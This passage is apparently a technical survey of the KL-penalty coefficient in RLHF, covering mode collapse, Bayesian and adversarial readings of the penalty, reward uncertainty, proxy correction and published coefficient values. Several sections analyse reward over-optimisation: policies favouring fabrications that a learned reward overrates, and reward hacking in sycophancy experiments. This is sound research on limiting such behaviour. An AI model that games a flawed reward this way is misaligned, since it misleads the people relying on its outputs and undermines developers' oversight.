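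However, a large gap in probability between two responses does not imply a large gap between the opinions they express. Suppose a model outputs "Tea." 10% of the time and also has a thousand longer ways of recommending tea, each with a probability of 0.01%. The short answer is a thousand times as likely as any one long answer, but the long answers together are as likely as the short one. Checking whether a minority opinion has disappeared therefore requires adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

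Preference matching also favours recommendations that can be worded in more ways. Suppose there are three equally good ways to recommend coffee and one to recommend tea, and 60% of labellers prefer each coffee answer to the tea answer. The matching policy gives each coffee answer 1.5 times the probability of the tea answer, so it recommends coffee 82% of the time. The KL-penalised optimum does not have this problem, because the reference divides its probability for coffee among the three wordings. Coffee's share then depends on how often the reference recommended it, not on the number of wordings.

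Most strings are meaningless, so the problem is severe in practice. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy bonus, its perplexity was 2,343, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. A perplexity of 2,343 corresponds to a typical token probability of one in 2,343. A Llama model trained this way filled one answer with the word "thank".

They therefore developed a conditional version, which uses the entropy bonus where the reference probability is above a threshold and the KL penalty elsewhere. In theory, the optimum matches preferences among all responses above the threshold. The thresholds they tested, between 0.1 and 0.5, are plausible for single tokens, but a long response almost never has a probability as high as 10%. If the code applied the thresholds token by token, the optimum would penalise a response for each token below the threshold, and matching would hold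 only among responses with no such tokens.

The method was tested by measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences. At β = 1, the conditional version reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama. The best result for OPT was a reduction from 1.16 to 0.68 nats at β = 0.1. The trained policies were closer to the reward model's preferences but still far from matching them. The Llama model's responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The fall in entropy is surprising for a method built on an entropy bonus.

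Xiao and colleagues want a model to match its labellers' preferences only on questions without a single correct answer, because on other questions it would repeat their mistakes at the rate they make them. Even for matters of taste, matching can satisfy fewer people than always giving the most popular answer. If there are two drinks and 60% of users want coffee, always suggesting coffee satisfies 60% of them, while suggesting it at random 60% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. Xiao and colleagues are more concerned with uses where the proportions themselves matter, such as when a restaurant chain asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu.

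### One good answer or several

Raters may also like several quite different answers equally well. Researchers often find that RL makes a model's output better but less varied, and they usually attribute this to the training algorithm. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective is the cause, because its exact optimum often has little variety. The paper counts an optimum as diverse only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability.

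Their argument uses the log-ratio of two responses under the Gibbs policy:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their relative probability under the Gibbs policy depends only on the difference in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 points makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as likely. A gap of 0.1 has no fixed meaning on an uncalibrated scale, but on the Bradley–Terry scale it means that labellers split 52.5% to 47.5%, so a difference that people can barely detect is enough to virtually eliminate one of the responses.

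If two responses have equal rewards, the Gibbs policy keeps them in their reference proportions at every β, so a correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer however weak the penalty is.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference log-probability, β determines which is more likely under the Gibbs policy. In one of their examples, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The common response is more likely above this value, and the higher-reward response is more likely below it. In their simulation, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

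Swapping the two policies in the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. With equal rewards, the optimum under the swapped penalty also keeps the reference's proportions. Textbooks call KL(π_ref‖π) "mass covering", meaning that it spreads probability over everything the reference does, and the usual KL(π‖π_ref) "mode seeking". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast comes from fitting a restricted distribution, such as one bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model can represent both peaks, so the contrast need not apply to it.

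Other researchers draw different conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses it to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the reference can produce keeps a nonzero probability. That is correct, but the probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, in which case the response will almost certainly never be sampled. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, treat it as a strength of RL that equally rewarded responses keep their proportions from the reference. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, they found that GRPO covered both groups at every positive β. They attribute RL's loss of variety to the optimisation process, not to the optimal policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement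 Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward and argues that the KL penalty merely counteracts it, and only when carefully tuned.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as collapse. Preserving the ratio between two correct answers preserves variety if the reference gives them 50% and 40% of its probability, but if it gives them 50% and 0.05%, users will hardly ever see the second.

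GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch of responses, it takes those with rewards above a threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

The added term exactly cancels the anchor's higher probability under the reference policy, so all the good responses are equally likely at the optimum. For example, at β = 0.01, a correct answer that is 15 times less likely than the anchor under that policy needs a bonus of only 0.027 points.

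In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, had to generate a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either answer. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to give. In many of the runs with MARA, it gave both numbers about equally often.

This test supports the fix better than the diagnosis. The Gibbs policy should keep the original proportions of 1s and 2s, so a run that ends with only 2s, the less likely answer at the start, has not reached the optimum. A weak penalty does little to prevent such drift. If the original model were evenly split, giving only one answer would reduce the penalised objective by β log 2, or 0.0007 points at β = 0.001. Optimisation therefore probably contributes a lot to the collapse here, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues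 argue.

In a second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended requests, using a learned reward model. They set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch and evaluated the results with a different reward model:

| Method | Training reward | Reward from the other model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
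| RLOO, a simpler relative of GRPO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the swapped penalty gives a convincing gain in variety, and that gain is modest. On a measure based on differences in meaning, every trained model gave less varied answers than the original. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found about 4–12% more high-scoring molecules than a standard method, but they were no more varied in overall structure.

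MARA could make over-optimisation worse when the reward is a learned proxy. Suppose a response is one billion times rarer than the anchor and scores above the threshold only because the reward model overrates it. At β = 0.1, MARA adds 2.07 points to its reward, and the optimal policy produces it as often as the best response. Under the ordinary objective, its low reference probability would still lower its probability under the optimal policy. The risk is smaller when a program can check whether each answer is correct. Like preference matching, MARA also treats different wordings of the same answer as separate responses, so it can increase the number of phrasings without adding new ideas.

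### Who controls the next step

A labeller judges a complete response, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note in *From r to Q* (2024) that PPO already works at the token level, even though its reward model was fitted to whole responses. PPO includes β log π_ref in the reward at each token, but adds the learned reward only at the last token.

The mismatch does not change the optimum. When the Gibbs policy's token probabilities are multiplied along a response, the soft value V of each partial response appears in the exponent twice, with opposite signs, so these values cancel. The product is π_ref(y|x) exp([r − V(x)]/β). Since V(x) is β log Z(x), this is the Gibbs policy for the whole response.

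A two-step example shows the cancellation. At the first step, the reference chooses A or B with equal probability. A ends the response with a reward of 1. After B, the reference writes a good ending with a reward of 3 10% of the time and a bad ending with a reward of 0 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, the average of exp(r/β) is 7.4 after A and 41.2 after B. The optimal policy therefore chooses B 84.8% of the time and then writes the good ending 97.8% of the time. The product, 83.0%, equals the probability given by the formula for whole responses. The average reward rises from 0.65 under the reference to 2.64 under the optimal policy.

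Now suppose the ending depends on a tool instead of the model. B means calling a booking service that finds a bargain 10% of the time, and A means buying an ordinary ticket. Nothing else changes. The model can still choose between A and B, but it can't make the service succeed.

Reweighting whole trajectories by exp(r/β), where a trajectory is the full record of actions and results, gives the same numbers as before. This amounts to assuming that the service will find a bargain 97.8% of the time. A policy that followed this calculation would choose B 84.8% of the time, but the service would still fail nine times out of ten. The policy's average reward would be 0.41, below the reference's 0.65.

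Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. At a random step, the value of an action is the ordinary average of the values that may follow, instead of β times the logarithm of an average exponential. B is worth 0.3 points instead of 1.86, so the optimal policy chooses it only 19.8% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.86. In a longer task, the soft value is still correct at the steps where the policy chooses.

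Eysenbach and Levine describe the error as risk-seeking, because the logarithm of an average exponential is roughly the expected reward plus a bonus for variance. The error can also make a rare disaster barely affect the value. Suppose a command earns 1 point nine times out of ten but otherwise deletes a user's files, which scores −100. Its expected reward is −9.1. At β = 0.5, the trajectory formula values it at 0.95, close to the 1 point it would be worth if it never deleted the files.

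PPO and similar methods avoid this error when they sample the tool's real results and update only the model's own tokens, because they then maximise the average reward over those results. Methods that select or reweight finished trajectories are more likely to make it. If a developer collected runs of the booking task, kept those that earned 3 points and trained the model to imitate them, every example would contain a call to the service, so the model would learn to always call it and would earn 0.3 points on average.

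DPO also relies on the cancellation that random results disrupt. If the model called the service in two runs and only one succeeded, it made the same choice in both, so the two log-ratios are equal and DPO's formula predicts that labellers will prefer each run half the time. But labellers will nearly always prefer the successful run, and no change to the model's choice between A and B can account for that preference.

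## Reading the coefficient as uncertainty about the reward

Two theories derive the penalised objective from a developer's uncertainty, which gives β a meaning beyond being a setting to tune. In the Bayesian theory, the reward is evidence about which responses are good, and 1/β is the strength of that evidence. In the adversarial theory, the reward may be wrong, and β determines how large an error the policy is robust to.

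### The reference policy as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then normalises. The Gibbs policy has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the Gibbs policy as the posterior. The evidence is the supposition that the response is good. The loss identity shows that maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), so training is variational inference, a search for the policy closest to the posterior.

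The Bayesian reading explains why the target of training is a distribution. At β = 0 only the expected reward counts, so a policy that always gives the top-scoring response is optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They see value in a full distribution even when a user needs only one translation or summary, because the spread of a model's outputs measures its uncertainty and the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

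The reading also separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target is clearly the reference policy restricted to responses without swearing, and nobody needs to choose a β. The target is harder to choose with a graded reward, because someone has to decide how much more likely a response should become for each extra point of reward.

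Bayes' rule doesn't settle the choice of β. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the Gibbs policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by the labellers' preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Bayes' rule would give the same result if 1/β independent labellers had each supplied the same evidence. If labellers prefer one answer by three to one, the policy with β = 1 counts that preference once and multiplies the reference odds by 3. With β = 0.1, it counts the preference ten times and multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

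Counting the evidence ten times, as β = 0.1 does, is reasonable if ten independent sources agree, but a reward model is only one source, and its mistakes are also counted ten times. The Bayesian reading therefore describes over-optimisation quite well, as overconfidence from treating one source as many. It would suggest β = 1 or higher for a reward model with systematic errors, but most of the experiments described so far used 0.1 or less, and some got their best results at the low end. Those experiments measured the quality of responses, and a policy more concentrated than the posterior can score better on that measure.

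Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little guidance on hyperparameters. They also list as unexplained the finding that reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL during training. The square-root law for Gaussian rewards explains this growth, but it holds at any β, so it doesn't help in choosing β.

### Is a distribution the goal?

For many tasks, a distribution over responses has no value in itself. Someone who asks for a diagnosis wants the one that looks best given the available information, and choosing at random among several can only lower the expected quality. If a user wants ten varied drafts, a developer can reward each draft for differing from the others, which is a more direct way to get variety than keeping the policy close to the reference.

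Random choice does help in one situation that Eysenbach and Levine analyse. Suppose a user wants one of two answers, and a model assigns 80% probability to the first and keeps trying until it gives the right one. If it always gives the first answer, it will never succeed when the second is right. It minimises the average number of attempts by choosing each answer with probability proportional to √p, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Here that means giving the first answer 67% of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average.

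This is one of the few arguments that produce a specific temperature. With log p as the reward, the optimum is the policy that maximum-entropy RL gives with an entropy weight of 2. But the argument assumes that the model forgets its failed attempts. A model that remembered them would try the more likely answer first and then the other, without any randomness, and would take 1.2 attempts on average.

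The penalty can also be justified without assuming that we want a distribution. It keeps the policy exploring, and it slows the policy's change so that developers can retrain the reward model before the policy moves far beyond the reward model's training data. On this view, the best value of β depends on how soon new labels arrive. PPO's own limit on each update can sometimes serve the same purpose.

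This defence assumes that people can eventually give good feedback. If they can't tell whether a complicated claim is true, new labels will repeat the old mistakes, so there is a lasting reason to stay near the reference policy. Someone who wants a model to predict the world also has a lasting reason to stay near it, because they value the reference policy's probabilities themselves. The Bayesian reading describes what they want, which is those predictions conditioned on some further fact.

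### The penalty as an adversary

In the adversarial theory, the policy plays against an opponent who may alter the reward within limits. Eysenbach and Levine proved that a policy's expected reward plus its entropy equals its lowest expected reward under any altered reward of the form r − log q, where q can be any policy. In their example, one action has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1. At a temperature of 1, the optimal policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and the altered reward that is worst for this policy is 2.31 for both actions.

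This adversary raises both rewards, so the result guarantees little robustness to a reward that is too high. The original reward isn't in the set either. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace this oddity to using entropy instead of a KL divergence from a reference. With a uniform reference in the same example, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so the worst reward is 1.62 for either action.

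For a KL penalty, let Δ(y) be the amount by which the proxy overstates response y. The adversary may choose any Δ for which

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The set of altered rewards r − Δ is the robust set. For any policy, E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) is exactly the lowest average of r − Δ over this set, and the adversary's best choice is

Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

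The altered reward r − Δ is then the adjusted reward from the earlier test for the optimum. Under the Gibbs policy, it is the same for every response. Brekelmans and colleagues identify this equality with the indifference at an equilibrium of a two-player game.

β is therefore measured in points of reward per nat. For each nat by which the policy raises a response's log-probability, it guards against the reward being overstated by β points. At β = 0.1, making a response ten times as likely is worthwhile only if its score would still justify the change after subtracting 0.23 points.

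The robust set also limits how much the proxy can overrate any one response. If the reference gives a response probability q, the proxy must overstate its reward by less than β log(1/q), because otherwise that response's term alone would bring the average to 1 or more. For a one-in-a-million response, the limit is 1.4 points at β = 0.1 and 6.9 points at β = 0.5. A stronger penalty therefore protects against larger errors but guarantees a lower reward. Eysenbach and Levine's entropy version had suggested that more regularisation could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this is another result of leaving out the reference.

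### A lower bound on the gold reward

A real reward model's errors may not fit the robust set, but a similar guarantee holds for any errors. The inequality E[r] ≤ β log Z + β KL, derived earlier from the loss identity, is true for any function in place of r. Substituting the error r − g and rearranging gives

E_π[g] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp((r − g)/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the penalised objective. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for a given β the Gibbs policy has the best guarantee whatever the errors are, and the errors matter only for choosing β.

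Suppose that the errors are Gaussian over the reference policy's responses, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The last term is then s²/(2β), and at a divergence of K the bound subtracts

βK + s²/(2β)

from the proxy reward. The deduction is smallest at β = s/√(2K), where it equals s√(2K). With s = 0.5 and K = 8 nats, the best β is 0.125, and the deduction is 1 + 1 = 2 points. If the proxy rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the Gibbs policy at 8 nats gains 4 points of proxy reward, so it must have gained at least 2 points of gold reward. If the error is also independent of quality, the true gain is 3.

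The inequality holds for every positive β, so the β in the bound need not be the one used in training. In this example, the Gibbs policy reaches 8 nats when training uses β = 0.25, twice the value that gives the tightest bound. Another nat of divergence raises the proxy reward by the training β and the deduction by the β that gives the tightest bound, so the guarantee improves as long as the training β is larger. For Gaussian rewards and errors, the training β is always larger if s is smaller than the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

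The guarantee and the gold reward may peak at different values of β. In the earlier example with mediocre responses, good ones and rare fabrications, the gold reward peaks at β = 0.64. The guarantee peaks under a much stronger penalty, at about β = 1.08, even when the bound uses the exact distribution of errors. Stopping training where the guarantee peaks would give a mean gold reward of 0.70 instead of 0.76.

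The guarantee is pessimistic because it uses only the policy's proxy reward and its KL divergence. It therefore has to cover a policy whose divergence comes entirely from shifting probability to overrated responses. At β = 1.08 the divergence is 0.11 nats, which would be enough to make fabrications 4% of responses. Most of the Gibbs policy's divergence comes from shifting probability from mediocre responses to good ones, and fabrications make up only 0.9% of its responses.

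The Gaussian formula can also subtract too little. The errors in this example have a standard deviation of only 0.13 because fabrications are rare under the reference policy. At β = 0.33 the formula would subtract 0.29 points, but the proxy overstates the gold reward by 1.74. A safe bound requires the full average of exp((r − g)/β). Rare, large errors dominate this average, so estimating it requires gold scores for the responses where they occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

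*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula of the same form, β = √(Var_ref(r)/(2K)), but uses the spread of the reward instead of the spread of its error. When rewards are Gaussian, this coefficient makes the KL divergence equal to the budget K. For other rewards it is approximate. In the two-response example it gives 0.62, while the exact value is 0.50. The formula does not determine K, which still has to be chosen.

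Wu and colleagues interpret the budget as a measure of noise in the reference policy, since a worse starting point calls for a wider search and a smaller β. They tested this by fine-tuning reference models on a growing share of responses labellers had rejected, with the DPO data unchanged. The best β fell as that share rose. When they instead flipped 40% of the preference labels, lowering β didn't restore performance, so they added a second coefficient that changes the weight of doubtful comparisons.

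How noise should affect the choice of β therefore depends on where the noise is. Noise in the reference policy is a reason to move further from that policy, while noise in the reward increases s and is a reason to stay closer to it. A developer who finds poor responses in the training data needs to know whether they affected the reference policy or the reward.

### Uncertainty about individual rewards

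A reward model could also report how sure it is of each score. In Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, each response has a whole distribution of possible rewards, and the two theories turn this distribution into a single effective reward:

Bayesian: β log E[exp(r/β)]

robust: −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the possible rewards for a response are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, these become μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). Here σ measures uncertainty about one response's reward, not the spread of rewards across responses.

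The two readings give the same Gibbs policy when the reward is known, but uncertainty raises an answer's effective reward on the Bayesian reading and lowers it on the robust one. Suppose one answer is certain to earn 1 point, and a second answer's reward has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.5, the second answer's effective reward is 1.15 on the Bayesian reading and 0.65 on the robust one. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the Gibbs policy gives the second answer 57% of the time on the Bayesian reading and 33% on the robust one.

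The Bayesian version favours uncertainty because it conditions on the response being good, which favours responses with a chance of a very high reward. The same mistake made a policy overvalue the booking service that rarely found a bargain. Someone who wants the highest average reward should use μ alone, and the resulting policy gives the second answer 45% of the time.

If the reward model's distributions are accurate, μ is already right on average, even for the responses that training selects. The robust deduction protects against inaccurate distributions. It can help in practice because a policy trained against a reward model tends to find the responses on which that model is overconfident.

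Hahami and colleagues note that the β in the policy's penalty and the β in the robust formula have different roles and need not be equal, although they set them equal for simplicity. The two even have opposite effects. A larger β permits larger errors in the robust set of Brekelmans and colleagues, but it weakens the adversary in the formula for uncertain rewards, where the adversary incurs a penalty of β for each nat by which it distorts the stated distribution. If a developer halves a shared β, the policy moves more freely while the deduction for uncertainty doubles.

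The robust formula also connects three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately to do the same job. The formula approaches the average score as the adversary's β grows, and the lowest score as β falls to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). Developers have used all three rules, and they usually choose λ by trial and error.

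The variance rule breaks down when β is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.1, the exact robust formula gives −0.84, while the variance rule gives −2.6, far below the lowest score. At β = 0.5, the variance rule is too high, giving −0.04 when the exact value is −0.23.

Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. If every model overrates the same fabrications, their scores agree and the deduction is zero. Hahami and colleagues add that the usual training labels hide uncertainty, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference are both recorded as a win. Tuning λ by hand may partly compensate for these problems, and fixing it at the theoretical value of 1/(2β) would remove that compensation.

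### Correcting the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it is better to change the reward than to add a KL penalty. The penalty leaves the flawed reward as it was and shrinks the set of policies that training can reach, which may exclude good policies far from the reference.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the penalised objective is also the expected value of an altered reward, r − β log(π/π_ref). But the alteration depends only on how much more likely training has made a response. If training has made an excellent response and a fabrication both ten times as likely, the penalty deducts the same amount from each. A better correction would use information about which scores are wrong.

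Wang and colleagues also object to judging a policy by its worst-case reward, which is the criterion behind both the KL penalty and the robust ensemble formula. They instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same altered reward. Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and an adversary may change the scores by 2.5 points in total. The policy with the highest worst-case reward chooses each response a third of the time, because the adversary would take points from whichever response was most common. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses them 48%, 44% and 8% of the time, mostly splitting its choices between the two responses that might plausibly be best.

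The regret method provably achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case method whenever the proxy ranks all responses correctly. But in that case, always giving the top-ranked response would do better than either method.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a proxy that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs, using five random seeds. The rewards below are gains over the starting policy:

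| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO, and so did the worst-case reward method. This supports the complaint that pessimism can do more harm than good. The experiment doesn't show that the regret method beats an explicit KL penalty, because the training runs didn't include one. Wang and colleagues also used a gold model to tune their settings, and even their best method could deteriorate once the policy drifted far enough.

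Their method still uses KL divergence. They let the adversary's budget grow with the policy's divergence from the reference, and justify this with the same inequality that gives the lower bound on gold reward. The divergence then indicates how far to trust the reward, without directly restricting the policy.

A more direct correction is to collect true labels and repair the proxy before optimising it. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in the gold objective is at most

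(1/(2β)) × C × variance of the remaining error.

The variance is measured over the responses chosen for labelling. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability of being chosen for labelling. With a weaker penalty, a repair of the same quality gives a weaker guarantee.

Which responses are labelled can matter more than how many. In the example with fabrications, even hundreds of labels on the reference policy's responses would often fail to reveal the problem, but ten labels on the output of a policy trained on the flawed reward at β = 0.33 would reveal it 99.7% of the time. Once the reward model scores fabrications correctly, lowering β only raises the gold reward.

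Dandapanthula and colleagues choose responses to label in a similar way, starting from the policy that training on the uncorrected proxy would produce and giving extra weight to its rarer responses. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking, which persisted when the labels were on the original model's responses instead. Their method assumes that the true reward and the corrected one both lie within a chosen distance of the original proxy, an assumption they say typically can't be verified. If the true reward is further from the proxy than that, the corrected reward may still overrate responses that no expert has seen, and the policy will still need a constraint.

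## Choosing the coefficient in practice

Developers often choose β by trying a few values, and published choices range from zero to a starting value of 0.5. The other methods instead require a developer to know a safe distance from the reference policy, the amount of preference data, or the true quality of a sample of responses. Many developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers.

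### Published coefficients

Several of the early values come from three OpenAI papers: *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) and the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models, and *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes those of the Chinese company Baichuan. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) presents a framework in which language models stand in for human labellers, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods. For 2026, Lambert gives the settings of open-instruct, an open training library, and of several models that use tools, including TMax, a terminal agent he helped develop.

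| Source | KL coefficient | Details |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 0.05 | final divergence of 14–19 nats |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 0.02 in most runs | 0.01 and 0.03 in earlier trials |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | best at about 0.01–0.02 | 0 and 2 both did badly |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 0.02 or 0.002 | human or simulated labels |
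| *Llama 2* | 0.01 or 0.005 | models up to 13B, or 34B and 70B |
| *Baichuan 2* | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 350 iterations |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05 or 0.0325 | smaller or 70B reward models |
| open-instruct, from Lambert | 0.05 | fixed |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3 and TMax, from Lambert | 0 | models trained to use tools |

The InstructGPT values have the best support because they come from a sweep with human evaluation. The book-summarising team chose β ad hoc to bring the divergence into a range they considered reasonable. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowered β for its largest reward models because this improved pilot runs, which fits the finding that better reward models are harder to over-optimise.

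These numbers cannot be compared directly, because the effect of β depends on the spread of the rewards. *AlpacaFarm* needed coefficients that differed by a factor of ten for two kinds of label, and warns that a suitable value depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops. *Llama 2* whitens its reward scores, partly to balance them against the penalty. The book-summarising team only shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which does not change the optimal policy.

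*Unpacking DPO and PPO* nevertheless reports that its PPO runs were quite robust to large differences in the range of the reward models' scores. Such differences would matter greatly at the Gibbs optimum, so these runs probably ended well short of it.

The other published runs may have stopped early too. If rewards for each prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the Gibbs policy for β = 0.05 is 200 nats from the reference. The policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ended at 14–19 nats, so either the standard deviation was only about 0.3 or training stopped long before the optimum. For *Llama 2*'s smallest coefficient, the same calculation gives 20,000 nats, far beyond the range where a Gaussian could describe real rewards. Meta trained for 200–400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop, and that decision may have mattered as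 much as β.

Implementations can also differ in whether they sum or average the divergence over tokens. In the usual PPO setup, which *Safe RLHF* (2023) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe, each token has its own penalty. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response, so β has its usual meaning. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, averages the log-ratio over the tokens instead. For a 200-token response, a coefficient of 1 under averaging is as strong as 0.005 under summing.

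Averaging also makes the penalty depend on length. Suppose an answer has a total log-ratio of 10 nats. If the model doubles the answer's length by adding text that the reference policy is equally likely to write, the total stays at 10 nats but the averaged penalty falls by half. If the reward model already favours long answers, the penalty would then do less to counter that bias as answers grow.

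### Aiming for a KL budget

A developer can avoid the problem of reward units by choosing a KL budget K and letting an algorithm find β. The task is then to maximise E[r] among policies whose divergence is at most K. The standard approach puts a price on divergence and looks for the price at which the best policy just meets the limit. That price is β. At a given β, the highest possible value of E[r] − β(KL − K) is

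D(β) = β log Z + βK,

and the β that solves the original problem is the one that minimises D. Optimisers call this the dual problem. Differentiating gives

dD/dβ = K − KL,

where KL is the divergence of the Gibbs policy at that β. Moving downhill on D therefore means raising β when the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget.

Ziegler and colleagues' controller follows this rule. It changes β by 2% per step when the policy's KL divergence is more than 20% away from its target, and by less when the divergence is closer.

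In the two-response example with a 50/50 reference, suppose the KL budget K is 0.328 nats and β starts at 1. The Gibbs policy's divergence from the reference is then 0.111 nats, 66% below K, so the controller cuts β by 2%, to 0.98. Further cuts bring β to 0.5, where the divergence equals K.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has a matching method. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trained simulated and real robots with an entropy bonus. They found that the temperature α had to compensate for the scale of the reward, and that a poor choice could drastically reduce performance. They therefore fixed a target entropy H̄ and adjusted α during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes out the loss that α minimises:

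J(α) = E[−α(log π + H̄)] = α(H(π) − H̄).

Its slope is H(π) − H̄, so α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. If the reference is uniform over N actions, the policy's entropy is log N − KL, so a target entropy of H̄ is the same as a KL budget of K = log N − H̄. The slope then equals K − KL, as in the KL problem. In the two-response example, a budget of 0.328 nats corresponds to a target entropy of 0.365 nats, and both methods settle at a temperature of 0.5.

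Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic tuning largely removed the need to adjust the temperature for each task. Automatic tuning can't do as much for RLHF. A robot's reward usually measures what its designer wants, so a bad entropy target leads to a low reward. In RLHF, a KL budget that is too large produces a high proxy reward, and the damage appears only in the gold reward, which is not an input to the controller.

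Controllers can also overshoot, because the dual argument assumes that the policy reaches its optimum at each β, but β changes before it does. Training starts at the reference policy, where the divergence is zero, so Ziegler's controller begins by cutting β at every step. If the policy takes 100 updates to come within 20% of its budget, β will by then have fallen to 13% of its starting value. It can then rise by at most 2% per step, so it needs 35 steps to double. Ziegler and colleagues trained for about 2,000 updates on their style tasks, which left time for β to recover, but a short run might end before β has settled.

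The details vary widely between two papers from 2026. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) multiplies or divides β by 1.5 whenever the divergence is more than 20% from a target of 0.03, and keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. Five steps can cross that range, and the lower limit stops β from collapsing early in training. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) starts with a coefficient of 0.5 and aims for a divergence of 3.0. This target is 100 times the first, but the two are equivalent for a 100-token answer if the first is an average per token and the second is a total.

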